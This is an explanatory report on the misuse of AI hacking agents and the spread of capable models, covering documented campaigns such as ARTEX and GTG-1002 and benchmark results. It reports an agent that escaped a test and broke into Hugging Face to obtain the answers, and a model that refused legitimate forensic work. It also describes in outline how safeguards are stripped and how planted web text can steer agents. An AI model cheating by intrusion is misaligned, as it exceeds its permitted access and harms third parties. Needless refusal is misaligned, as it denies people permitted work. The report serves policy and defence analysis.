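# Misuse of AI agents for cyberattacks, and controls on the spread of capable models

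## What is an AI agent for hacking, and what does proliferation mean here?

An AI agent for hacking is an AI model connected to software tools so that it can plan and carry out a series of actions against a computer system. Security firms use such agents to test their clients' defences, and criminals and states use them to break in. Software has long automated single steps of an intrusion, such as scanning a network for known flaws, but a trained person had to choose and combine the steps. Models have begun to do that work. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) dates the first experiments to the months after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and reports that by July 2026 a model had carried out an entire ransomware operation (an attack that locks a victim's files and demands payment). Proliferation, a term from nuclear arms control, here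 means the spread of this hacking capability to more people, groups and states.

### Models, weights and frameworks

The models in question are large language models, which take in text and produce text, including computer code. Each model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm runs enormous numbers of examples through the network and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The result is essentially a very large file of numbers. Anyone who has that file and enough hardware can run the model and change it. Some developers publish the file, and their models are called open-weight. Developers of closed models keep the file and sell hosted access, which lets customers use the model over the internet while it runs on a provider's computers.

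Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts. Changing an existing model costs far less. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples to improve one skill or change its behaviour. Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, so that the student gains some of the teacher's skill even if the student's developer has no access to the teacher's weights.

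A model alone only turns input into output. To turn it into an agent, a developer adds an agent framework (also called a "scaffold" or "harness"), which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and keeps it working on a task. The framework sends the model a goal and a list of available tools. The model's output names an action, such as opening a file or running a program. The framework carries out the action and returns the result to the model as new input. This cycle repeats until the task is finished or the budget runs out.

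The same general model can run in very different frameworks. It is a coding assistant when given a code editor, a company's source files and an instruction to fix a bug, and a security tester when given testing tools and a list of machines that a client wants checked. A criminal can turn the security tester on somebody else's machines with the same model and almost the same software. Happe and colleagues compare building such an agent to teaching students a method, whereas older exploit tools contained code written for one particular target. The model is also replaceable, so a framework can become much more capable with no further work from its developer. The research prototype cochise reportedly improved 16- to 25-fold with the generation of models released around November 2025.

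People do not agree on what counts as an "agent". Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found that computer scientists have used the word in conflicting ways since the 1970s, and that the leading companies still emphasize different things. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while its competitor Anthropic emphasizes models that direct their own processes and use of tools. A program that calls one tool when asked is an agent under some definitions but not others, so two honest counts of "attacks by AI agents" can differ widely.

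### The course of an intrusion

Most intrusions pass through four broad stages. First, the attacker looks for targets and learns what systems they run. Next, the attacker gets in, perhaps through a software flaw, a stolen password or an employee's unwitting help. The first machine is seldom the one the attacker wants, so they then extend their access to other machines and accounts. Finally, they usually take data, and sometimes destroy it or lock it for ransom.

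A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that an attacker could use. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses it. An attacker who knows of a vulnerability still needs an exploit to break in, and developing one has traditionally required a specialist. A zero-day vulnerability is one that the software's maker does not yet know about, and so has had no days to fix.

Older security tools follow fixed rules, and running one twice gives much the same output. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes an agent as able to pick out the promising parts of an application, write an exploit for them and interpret the result, without a script for each possibility. Happe and colleagues argue that agents remove three limits at once: the range of things the tool might do, the damage it might cause, and the number of people with the skill to operate it. Individual limits had loosened before. Collections of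 ready-made exploits, for instance, gave many more people attack code, but the set of exploits was fixed and the operator chose the target. They reason that when only one limit loosens, the others can compensate. The argument is conceptual and they do not measure the effect, but it does explain why customs developed for older hacking tools fit agents badly.

An agent that is skilled at one stage of an attack may still fail to complete the whole sequence. For example, it might find a flaw but be unable to navigate the network once inside. Researchers test the whole sequence on a cyber range, a simulated computer network where they can observe an attack without harming anyone.

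### How much the person hands over

A person can delegate hacking to a model to three degrees. With the least delegation, the person asks the model for advice but does all the hacking themselves. With more, the person directs an agent step by step, reading each result before ordering the next action. With the most, the person sets a goal and the agent does the rest.

Researchers have drawn finer scales. *Cybersecurity AI* adapts the levels engineers use for self-driving cars into six, from no tools at all to a system that handles every security task without human help. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user, and treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. A developer can build a highly capable agent that stops often to ask for instructions, or let a weak one run unattended on simple jobs. The fact that an attack ran without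 supervision is therefore poor evidence that the agent was highly capable.

Uplift, meaning what an attacker can do with AI beyond what the same attacker could do without it, is a better measure of an agent's danger than the share of the work it performs. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had automated 80 to 90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions, which puts the case somewhere between directing and full delegation. Experts who automate that much of their work may only save time, whereas advice alone may help a beginner succeed at something they otherwise couldn't do.

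Happe and colleagues argue that requiring a person to approve each step would not solve the problem of misuse. A criminal will approve the attack, although the requirement does let a well-meaning operator catch unintended harm.

### Misuse and accident

Bengio and colleagues distinguish malicious use, where someone deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, from malfunction, where the system fails to operate as its developer or user intended. Either can lead to a cyberattack by an agent. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July 2026 an agent running its models escaped from a test of hacking skill and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets, to get the test's answers.

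Specialists disagreed about whether the agent had "gone rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, that it had not, because it did what it was asked and cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was a fair word for conduct so far outside what OpenAI intended, even if the model had no malicious goal. On either view, the incident was an accident because nobody had set out to attack Hugging Face. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the US lawmakers who formed the caucus in November 2026 also listed "catastrophic misuse" and "loss of control" as distinct dangers.

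This report covers misuse. Preventing accidents largely means containing agents, monitoring them and training them better, while preventing misuse depends much more on who can obtain an agent and what they ask it to do. Some cases are hard to classify. Someone can plant text on a website that leads a visiting agent to attack a third party, in which case the culprit is whoever planted the text rather than the agent's user. A criminal's agent may also do more damage than the criminal wanted. This still counts as misuse because a person chose to send the agent against a system without permission, and Happe and colleagues hold that users remain responsible for the foreseeable actions they delegate.

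### Dual use

Hacking is "dual use", meaning that defenders need almost everything attackers need. In penetration testing, which is a legitimate profession, experts attack a system with its owner's permission to find the weaknesses before someone else does. They search for vulnerabilities, write exploits and see how far into the network they can get, which would be a crime without that permission.

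However, the permission is given in a contract or a conversation that the model can't inspect. A tester and a thief may word a request to find a way into a certain server identically, and the thief can claim to be a tester. Safeguards against misuse, such as trained refusals, filters on requests and answers, and account bans, therefore have to rely on indirect signs, and they sometimes block legitimate work or allow misuse. Happe and colleagues recount that when Hugging Face was investigating the July break-in, its preferred model, Anthropic's Opus, refused the forensic work because of its cybersecurity safeguards, so the company turned to an open-weight model.

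### What can spread

Comparisons with weapons are only partly apt. A biological laboratory is expensive to set up, as Happe and colleagues point out, whereas an existing language model is cheap to start using and even cheaper to pass on. The word "capability" is too vague for deciding what to control, because at least four different things can spread: hosted access, weights, agent frameworks and the ability to make new models.

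With hosted access, every request goes through the provider, which can monitor or refuse requests, close an account, or alter the model for every customer at once. The provider can also stage a release, giving a model first to selected users and only later, or never, to everyone. Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview in this way in April 2026. Controlling hosted access therefore means that a company must police use continuously. The company can correct its mistakes, but it has to tell good customers from bad ones, and companies' own abuse reports show that attackers get past their controls.

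Anyone who has a model's weights can run it offline, where no provider sees the requests, and can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning. Websites can take down a published model, but Bengio and colleagues stress that release is irreversible, because private copies remain and the developer cannot force a fix onto them. Hardware limits use somewhat, since the largest models need more computing power than most people own. Otherwise, the important decisions come before release: what goes into the training data, how thoroughly the developer tests the model, and whether to publish it at all. For closed models, the equivalent task is protecting the weights from theft.

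Agent frameworks are ordinary software, small and easy to copy, and a better one can get better results from models already in circulation. Bengio and colleagues cite reports that outsiders using frameworks revealed greater hacking skill in models than pre-release testing had measured. Security researchers who find a vulnerability usually warn the software's maker and keep the exploit private until the flaw is fixed. That practice does not help much with a general-purpose agent, because there is no single vulnerability to report. The framework's developer has to decide what limits to build in and whether to publish, and anyone who has the source code can remove the limits.

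The ability to make new models is the slowest of the four to spread. Training a leading model from scratch takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, as well as data and expert staff. Chips are physical goods, so governments can count them and restrict their sale, and a training run of that size is hard to hide. Fine-tuning and distillation need far less, so a rule aimed at giant training runs won't cover them. Companies' account bans also can't stop a group that can train capable models on its own hardware.

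One of these can turn into another. A customer with only hosted access can collect a closed model's answers and distil them into a new model whose weights the customer owns. Theft can put a closed model's weights on someone else's computer. Even if neither happens, other developers may publish open-weight models that catch up. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of skill and an open-weight model matching it. This lag limits how long restrictions on hosted access alone can keep that skill scarce.

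## What have criminals and states already done with AI agents?

The public record of attacks with AI agents comes mostly from companies that sell AI models, security firms that investigate break-ins, and government agencies. It goes back at least to August 2025, when Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into and extort at least 17 organisations. In September 2025 Anthropic detected spies who had used the same agent against about thirty chosen targets. A year later, many apparently unconnected groups were using a single free framework to attack banks, government bodies and software companies.

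### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code. The company investigated for ten days, banned the accounts involved and warned the organisations it thought were affected. In November it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the attackers were a group sponsored by the Chinese state, which it labelled GTG-1002. The attackers had targeted roughly thirty organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them.

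The attackers had connected Claude to ordinary security testing tools, most of them freely available. Agents running on Claude scanned the targets' systems, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tried stolen credentials on other machines and sorted the data they collected. People chose the targets and approved the serious steps, such as the move from scanning to breaking in or the choice of what to take. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

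That percentage measures the amount of work, and it greatly understates the importance of the few decisions left to people, especially whom to attack. The agents also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. Claude sometimes listed credentials that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so somebody had to check the results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

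Several security specialists were unconvinced. Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let defenders search their systems for the same attacker. The researcher Kevin Beaumont suspected that these would have shown ordinary tools that existing defences catch. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told the news site Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. Others pointed out that hackers have automated their work with free tools for decades, and that only a handful of the thirty attempts had succeeded. Some suspected marketing, since Anthropic was describing the power of the kind of model it sells.

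These objections cast more doubt on how impressive the campaign was than on whether it happened. Anthropic was well placed to know what the attackers asked Claude to do, because every request passed through its service. It could see much less of what happened inside the victims' networks, and it didn't publish the victims' names or its evidence for blaming China.

### Google's reports in early 2026

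Three months later, the February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described more modest uses of AI in the last quarter of 2025. It found that groups linked to North Korea, Iran, China and Russia used Google's Gemini model mainly for research, writing code and phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files). Google's analysts had "not yet observed" any of these groups gaining abilities that would fundamentally change the threat.

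Most of the cases in that edition involve little delegation. A North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters had Gemini gather information on defence companies, including particular jobs and their salaries. An Iranian group used it to prepare believable cover stories and debug malware. One unidentified attacker used Gemini to look for specific people's email addresses and credentials, and soon afterwards the analysts saw a phishing campaign against all of those accounts, focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. This is good evidence that using a model contributed to a real attack, although a person could have done the same research more slowly with a search engine.

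Two groups based in China went further. APT31 tried out software that connects a model to hacking tools, and used Gemini to analyse possible weaknesses in specific American targets and plan tests of them. UNC795 used Gemini several days a week for help with its code and tried to build an AI tool for finding flaws in software. Gemini refused some of UNC795's requests, and Google disabled both groups' accounts. The analysts took these cases as signs of interest in agents. They had also found a tool whose sellers promised autonomous agents, but had seen no evidence of such capabilities in real attacks.

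Some malicious software has begun to call an AI model while it runs. HONESTCUE, a family of programs named by Google, sends a fixed request to Gemini, receives code and uses it to download and start a second malicious program. Google's analysts suspected that the developer was one person or a small group with modest skills, still testing the idea, and had not linked the software to any known attackers. Whether HONESTCUE counts as an agent depends on the definition, because the model supplies one piece of code and does not plan anything.

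Google's caution in February is consistent with Anthropic's disclosure in November. Google was mainly describing what people did with Gemini, and Gemini's records do not show attacks run on Claude.

By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group had changed its assessment and was describing attackers' use of AI as "industrial-scale", based on Gemini's records and on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (2026), a summary by a member of the team, adds that the analysts had for the first time identified a criminal using a zero-day exploit that they believed AI had helped to develop. Their judgement was only about how the exploit was written, and the criminal may have done the rest of the intrusion by hand.

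### Thousands of credentials in six hours

On 8 September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group published a case in which a criminal had handed most of an operation to AI agents. The report covers activity from the second quarter of the year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*. Mandiant's investigators traced the campaign to an unnamed attacker, suspected to be financially motivated. The attacker broke into one organisation's cloud systems, the rented computers on which many companies run their software, and used them as a base for attacking others.

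ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes how an attacker used an AI coding chatbot, a simple request and a set of instructions prepared in advance to plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials in less than six hours. Several agents searched for credentials and collected them, fixed problems as they arose and switched network addresses to avoid being blocked, all without an operator. The traffic looked legitimate because it came from the first victim's own addresses. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that the attack compromised thousands of credentials belonging to third parties.

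The case is better evidence of automation than the Gemini misuse in the February report, because investigators worked back from an actual break-in. People still got into the cloud systems, before the agents existed, and wrote the instructions. A stolen credential does harm only when somebody uses or sells it, so the total stolen doesn't measure the damage. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, thought the speed was the main lesson and expected criminals to prefer attacks that are "faster than we can respond to".

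Google's September report also describes a suspected case in which UNC6508, a group the analysts link to China, broke into cloud systems and ran an open-weight model there, where model providers could not have seen the activity.

### ARTEX

ARTEX is an open-source agent framework for penetration testing that needs little input beyond a goal described in words. It can use almost any model, including Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Chinese models such as DeepSeek.

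*FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) says Artex was released in August 2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) gives July instead. The FBI dates the first hostile campaigns to August, so attackers were using the framework within two months of its release.

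Journalists identified Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer, as ARTEX's author. On 8 October Li posted a statement that malicious actors had abused the tool, and denied responsibility for their crimes. Li seems to have withdrawn the code separately. Greig writes that Li "eventually" removed it, and the FBI mentioned the removal on 13 November. The removal made little difference by then, as the FBI found that ARTEX continued to spread through modified versions, local adaptations, archived copies and a commercial edition.

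The security firm Censys found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the public internet. The total number of installations is probably much higher, because many would be behind firewalls or on private networks. The count shows how far the software has spread, but not how often it has been used in attacks, and some of the owners may be legitimate testers.

#### South Korean banks

A hacker broke into several South Korean financial institutions between late September and early October 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). In the main investigation, the American security firm CrowdStrike traced the attacker's servers and recovered records of the attacker's sessions with AI tools. It concluded in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), published on 7 October,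 that the attacker had used ARTEX alongside large language models and had taken data. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) names Claude as one of the tools.

Adam Meyers, who oversees the team, discussed the case with Moon (2026), in *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*. When asked what AI had enabled this relatively unskilled attacker to do, Meyers replied, "All of it." The tools found vulnerabilities in websites and exploited weaknesses in how those sites communicate with their databases, which previously took specialist knowledge. Meyers also blamed poor security. The attacker breached several of the institutions through systems for employees or loan brokers rather than their core banking systems, and Meyers suggested that a company that tested only its core systems would have left the others exposed.

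South Korean regulators confirmed hacking incidents at 16 financial companies that exposed the personal information of roughly 100,000 people. These totals cover the whole sector, so they are not a measure of what one hacker did.

The session records make this one of the best-documented cases of an agent in criminal use, but they are much weaker evidence of who the attacker was. While going through the sessions and servers, CrowdStrike's analysts found personal details linked to the suspected attacker. The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026) reported that these pointed to someone in Guangdong province. Claims Journal used the stronger word "likely" in its title, *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026). However, *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that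 the firm could not confirm the link, and CrowdStrike's own title calls the attacker unknown. Even if the details are right, living in Guangdong is not evidence that the attacker worked for the Chinese state.

#### The European Commission

On 22 October the European Commission, the European Union's executive body, detected the first signs of an attack on its systems. It confirmed this only on 19 November, after press reports. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, described an "AI-generated cyber campaign" that involved a publicly available AI tool, but did not name the tool, the attackers or a motive. The news outlet POLITICO reported that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, had identified a link to ARTEX. That is a credible source, but the Commission has not publicly confirmed the link.

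The attack reportedly disrupted personnel systems, including payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation services, for more than ten days. The Commission may have caused some of the disruption itself by taking several services offline as a precaution. Martin reports that the Commission notified affected individuals. Regnier said that investigators had found no evidence of a breach affecting staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand. He defended the month of silence by saying that publicising defensive measures could make them less effective.

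This was the Commission's third disclosed incident of the year. Attackers had exploited flaws in Ivanti's software in January and breached the Commission's cloud systems in March, but officials have not linked the three incidents. An organisation breached this often would probably have had another incident that autumn even without ARTEX, so it is hard to tell how much the framework added.

#### State groups and professional criminals

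Microsoft attributed another attack with ARTEX to Chinese state-backed hackers. The target was ConnectWise, whose software other businesses use to manage their computers. Specialists call this a supply chain attack, because a break-in at one supplier can give access to many of its customers. Greig, who reports the attribution, does not explain how Microsoft reached it, so outsiders have to take it largely on trust.

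Amazon reported on 13 November that its investigators had seen several separate groups with links to China using ARTEX. In one operation, the attackers stole credentials for AI services and used them to run agents that searched for more credentials, at the victims' expense. In another, attackers used live deepfakes to pass identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, concluded that frameworks like ARTEX had moved from experiments to "sustained, multi-objective offensive operations" with very little human intervention. Smaller groups could now run several intrusions at once, which they previously lacked the people to do.

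"Links to China" here could mean a government unit, a criminal gang, or a single Chinese speaker who likes a Chinese tool. ARTEX was written by a Chinese engineer and works well with cheap Chinese models, so Chinese-speaking hackers were perhaps always likely to be early users, whoever they worked for.

#### The FBI's alerts

In an alert on 13 November, the FBI warned that the ARTEX framework lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on many targets at once. The FBI said some intrusions had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access (the broad control that administrators have) in under three hours.

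The bureau had also examined copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled. Most often these used Chinese models, and DeepSeek's Flash models dominated because they were capable and cheap and had no visible safeguards against use in cyberattacks. As in South Korea, attackers' agents did particularly well against systems that get less attention from security staff, such as supplier portals, employee applications and old services that nobody had switched off.

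ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026) quotes the FBI's list of ten sectors targeted since August, including financial services, government, defence, energy, healthcare and telecommunications. The FBI's term is "targeting", which does not necessarily mean that organisations were breached. The alert came in the same month as several major technology failures, including an Outlook outage and a grounding of flights across the United States, but an FBI official told ABC News that ARTEX did not appear to be connected to them.

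On 5 December, the FBI widened its warning in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) explains that US agencies now use "super intelligence" to mean AI, so the title does not mean that the attackers had a new and superior kind of system. The FBI now described ARTEX as one example of a broader shift. It dated AI-enabled campaigns across several critical infrastructure sectors to "at least October", and mentioned law enforcement among the targets. It drew on victims' reports and its own investigations, but named no victims.

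The FBI, CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Amazon have each separately reported that attackers use ARTEX. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends*, written with Mandiant and published on 30 October 2026, describes recent intrusions in which attackers used such frameworks to automate most of the work. Nobody has published a figure for how many organisations attackers have breached this way.

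### An attack with nobody at the controls

On 16 November 2026 Google announced what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from beginning to end without human involvement. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system of several agents that uses both leading models and models running on the attackers' own machines. The agents watch for security fixes to widely used software. When a fix appears, they compare the old and new code to infer the flaw, then write an exploit and use it, presumably against sites that have not yet installed the fix.

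Victims' data on one of the attackers' servers suggested that the victims were French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google did not name a group or state, but it called the attackers Russian-speaking because of comments in the system's code. This is weak evidence, because the comments show at most which language a programmer used, the programmer may not be the attacker, and hackers have planted false clues before.

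Happe and colleagues describe a ransomware operation that a model had carried out in full by July. Google's claim of a first concerns a longer chain that starts with the discovery of the vulnerability, so both accounts may be right. The attack itself ran unattended, but somebody built the system, and a settings file marked where its user should enter the keys for paid services.

The same report mentions two more open-source frameworks, CAIRN and PentAGI, used in activity against an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia. It also describes a China-linked group that was building its own automated framework, probably for espionage. Removing every public copy of ARTEX would do little to hinder such a group.

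Google's analysts counted 22 zero-day vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier that year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The rise coincided with the spread of capable agents, but the count includes vulnerabilities exploited without AI, so it is hard to tell how much AI contributed. However, Google also observed that after the makers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits for them appeared within days. Most of these exploits did not work, and AI had probably written them.

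### The British assessment

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with reports from organisations in several sectors (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). ARTEX was the framework getting the most attention, and the agency named five others, including CAIRN and PentAGI. It attributed the rise largely to the wide availability of such frameworks, together with cheap open models and illegally resold access to hosted ones.

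Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, also reports the agency's view that none of the weaknesses attackers exploited were new and that the agents used tools a typical attacker could already get. The agency nevertheless saw a real advantage for attackers, because the agents worked faster than people without such tools, searched exhaustively, learned at once from failed attempts and cost little to run on a large scale. In minutes, an agent can find a forgotten key or an unprotected connection between two programs that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

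This is less alarming than Meyers's "All of it", but the NCSC had in mind a typical attacker, who already knows how to use the standard tools, while Meyers was talking about a beginner who did not.

The agency also found the activity noisy. An agent that tries everything sets off many alarms, which makes current frameworks easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future ones might be built for stealth. The FBI said something similar about ARTEX, but added that it works so fast that defenders struggle to keep up. Some intrusions took three hours, so an alarm is of limited use unless someone responds within that time.

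The NCSC's most encouraging claim is that good practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. The South Korean cases support this, since Meyers blamed basic failings there too. However, the agency is most likely to see noisy attacks on old weaknesses, and good practice offers less protection against zero-days. Good practice is also expensive and tedious, and most organisations have never followed it completely. Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, argued that the threat was growing because attackers could now find and exploit, at scale, weaknesses that organisations had previously tolerated.

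### Gaps in the record

Much of this evidence comes from companies reporting on their own customers. A model developer can study requests to its own service, and it decides which cases to publish. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts covers only people the company caught. If an attacker divides the work among models from several developers, each developer sees only a fragment, which may look harmless by itself. Security firms see the break-ins that their clients ask them to investigate. They also sell protection against the attacks they describe, and this may affect which findings they advertise.

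Attacks that use privately run models are largely invisible. Google learned of UNC6508's model because the group was suspected of installing it on other people's computers, and the FBI knew which models were popular with ARTEX users because it had examined attackers' own installations. Without such luck, investigators have only the traces in the victim's network, from which it can be very hard to tell whether a person, an ordinary script or an agent was responsible. State groups have the most reason and the most money to run models privately, so the public record probably understates what they do.

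The trend is also uncertain, for a related reason. Between February and November 2026, Google went from seeing interest in agents to announcing an attack that ran unattended, and the FBI and the NCSC both described a change in the autumn. It is unlikely that all three are wrong about the direction. But by November investigators were also looking much harder for AI, and ARTEX was a conspicuous, named tool. Investigators now attribute to agents some attacks that they would have recorded as ordinary hacking a year earlier.

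Most published numbers measure activity rather than harm. Agents can make attempts almost for free, so a hundredfold increase in attempts might bring only a few more successful break-ins, or none at a well-defended company. The firmest figures for harm are modest by the standards of large data breaches: about 100,000 people's details in South Korea, across incidents that may not all involve AI, and more than ten days of disrupted personnel services in Brussels. Espionage victims rarely publish what they lost, and some may not know they lost anything.

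## How well do AI agents hack in tests, and how far behind are downloadable models?

In tests, the best closed models can now break, without human help, into a simulated company network that has good defences and no deliberate weak point. In most recent estimates, open-weight models are four to seven months behind in hacking skill. Researchers use several kinds of test, and the same model can do well in one and poorly in another.

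### Short tasks, exploits and whole networks

The simplest tests are short tasks that each need one skill, such as breaking a weak cipher or working out what a program does without its source code. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, has 96 of them, sorted by how much experience a person would need to complete them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an AISI study from July 2026, used only 70 of them so that it could compare new models with old ones. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst. Another 25 suited an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 needed a practitioner with three to ten years, and eight needed an expert with more than ten.

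Short tasks are cheap to run and easy to mark, so researchers can average results over dozens of them to reduce the effect of luck. They also show roughly what level of human expertise a model can match in a given skill. However, they do not test whether it can combine those skills in one attack. The scale is also least precise at the top, where the strongest models differ, because it has only eight expert-level tasks.

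Exploit-development benchmarks test one skill in depth, showing whether a model can do a specialist's work at one stage of an attack. Researchers give the model a real vulnerability and measure how close it gets to a working exploit. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. According to TechInformed, a model earns credit for 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, which means the attacker can make the target run any code they like. A model can therefore score well without reaching the final milestone.

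A cyber range tests a longer sequence of attack steps. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and must complete 32 steps, ending with data theft. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The steps are checkpoints in a mostly fixed order. Later steps take longer and need more specialised knowledge, so a model that stops at step 16 has probably done much less than half the work. Ranges are the tests closest to a real attack, but they are slow to build, so researchers have only a few and one odd result can matter a lot.

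All of these scores depend on how much work the researchers let the model do, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt at a short task, with five attempts at each task, and 100 million for a run on the range. A bigger budget can change the result considerably, so a poor score can mean that the testers stopped the model early. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures skill by how long an expert would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, that length rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when the researchers reran its failed tasks with 10 million tokens.

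### How far closed models have come

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) still described autonomous attacks as limited. That was reasonable at the time, since no model had completed the hacking test The Last Ones. Two months later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first to complete it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

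That version finished the range in three of ten attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version finished it in six of ten, and also completed Cooling Tower, a range modelled on an industrial control system, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones three times. By the summer, four publicly released closed models had completed it.

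AISI had meanwhile begun building harder ranges. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) describes the hardest, Zero Energy, which took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC checked the design. The network follows many practices that defenders recommend. Unlike in earlier ranges, the designers did not build in a route to success, so nobody knew in advance whether one existed.

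On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy in every run they completed. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 12. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so one update cut the median time and cost by more than 60%.

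The testers saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments, and build or repair their own tools, none of which they had seen on their ranges before. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress caught the institute off guard. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that such progress changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

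AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary OpenAI customer would not get these results. Constantin also mentions a misconfiguration, which may mean the range was slightly less secure than its designers intended. Even so, all 23 completed runs succeeded, which is unlikely to be luck.

The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately and reached a slightly more cautious view. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model's average success was 100% on simulated network attacks and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored 94% and 85% on the same short challenges. Judged by these figures alone, the new model was a modest improvement, yet on Zero Energy it went from never succeeding to always succeeding. Small differences in reliability add up over a long attack. If an attack had 30 independent steps, a model that got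 each one right 94% of the time would finish about 16% of its attempts. (Real steps are neither independent nor equally hard, and a model can retry, so this only illustrates the effect.)

Irregular also found two weaknesses in GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 52% on evasion (avoiding detection), about the same as its predecessor's 51%, and it failed against fully hardened targets. That failure is hard to reconcile with the Zero Energy result unless the two groups of testers mean different things by "hardened". They probably do, because Zero Energy follows many good practices but not all of them. Irregular still concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

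Scores on exploit benchmarks have risen just as fast. In July 2026 the strongest closed models reached arbitrary code execution on about 20 of ExploitBench's 41 vulnerabilities. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score by the time OpenAI released it. The model had also found exploitable zero-day vulnerabilities in browsers and operating systems on its own.

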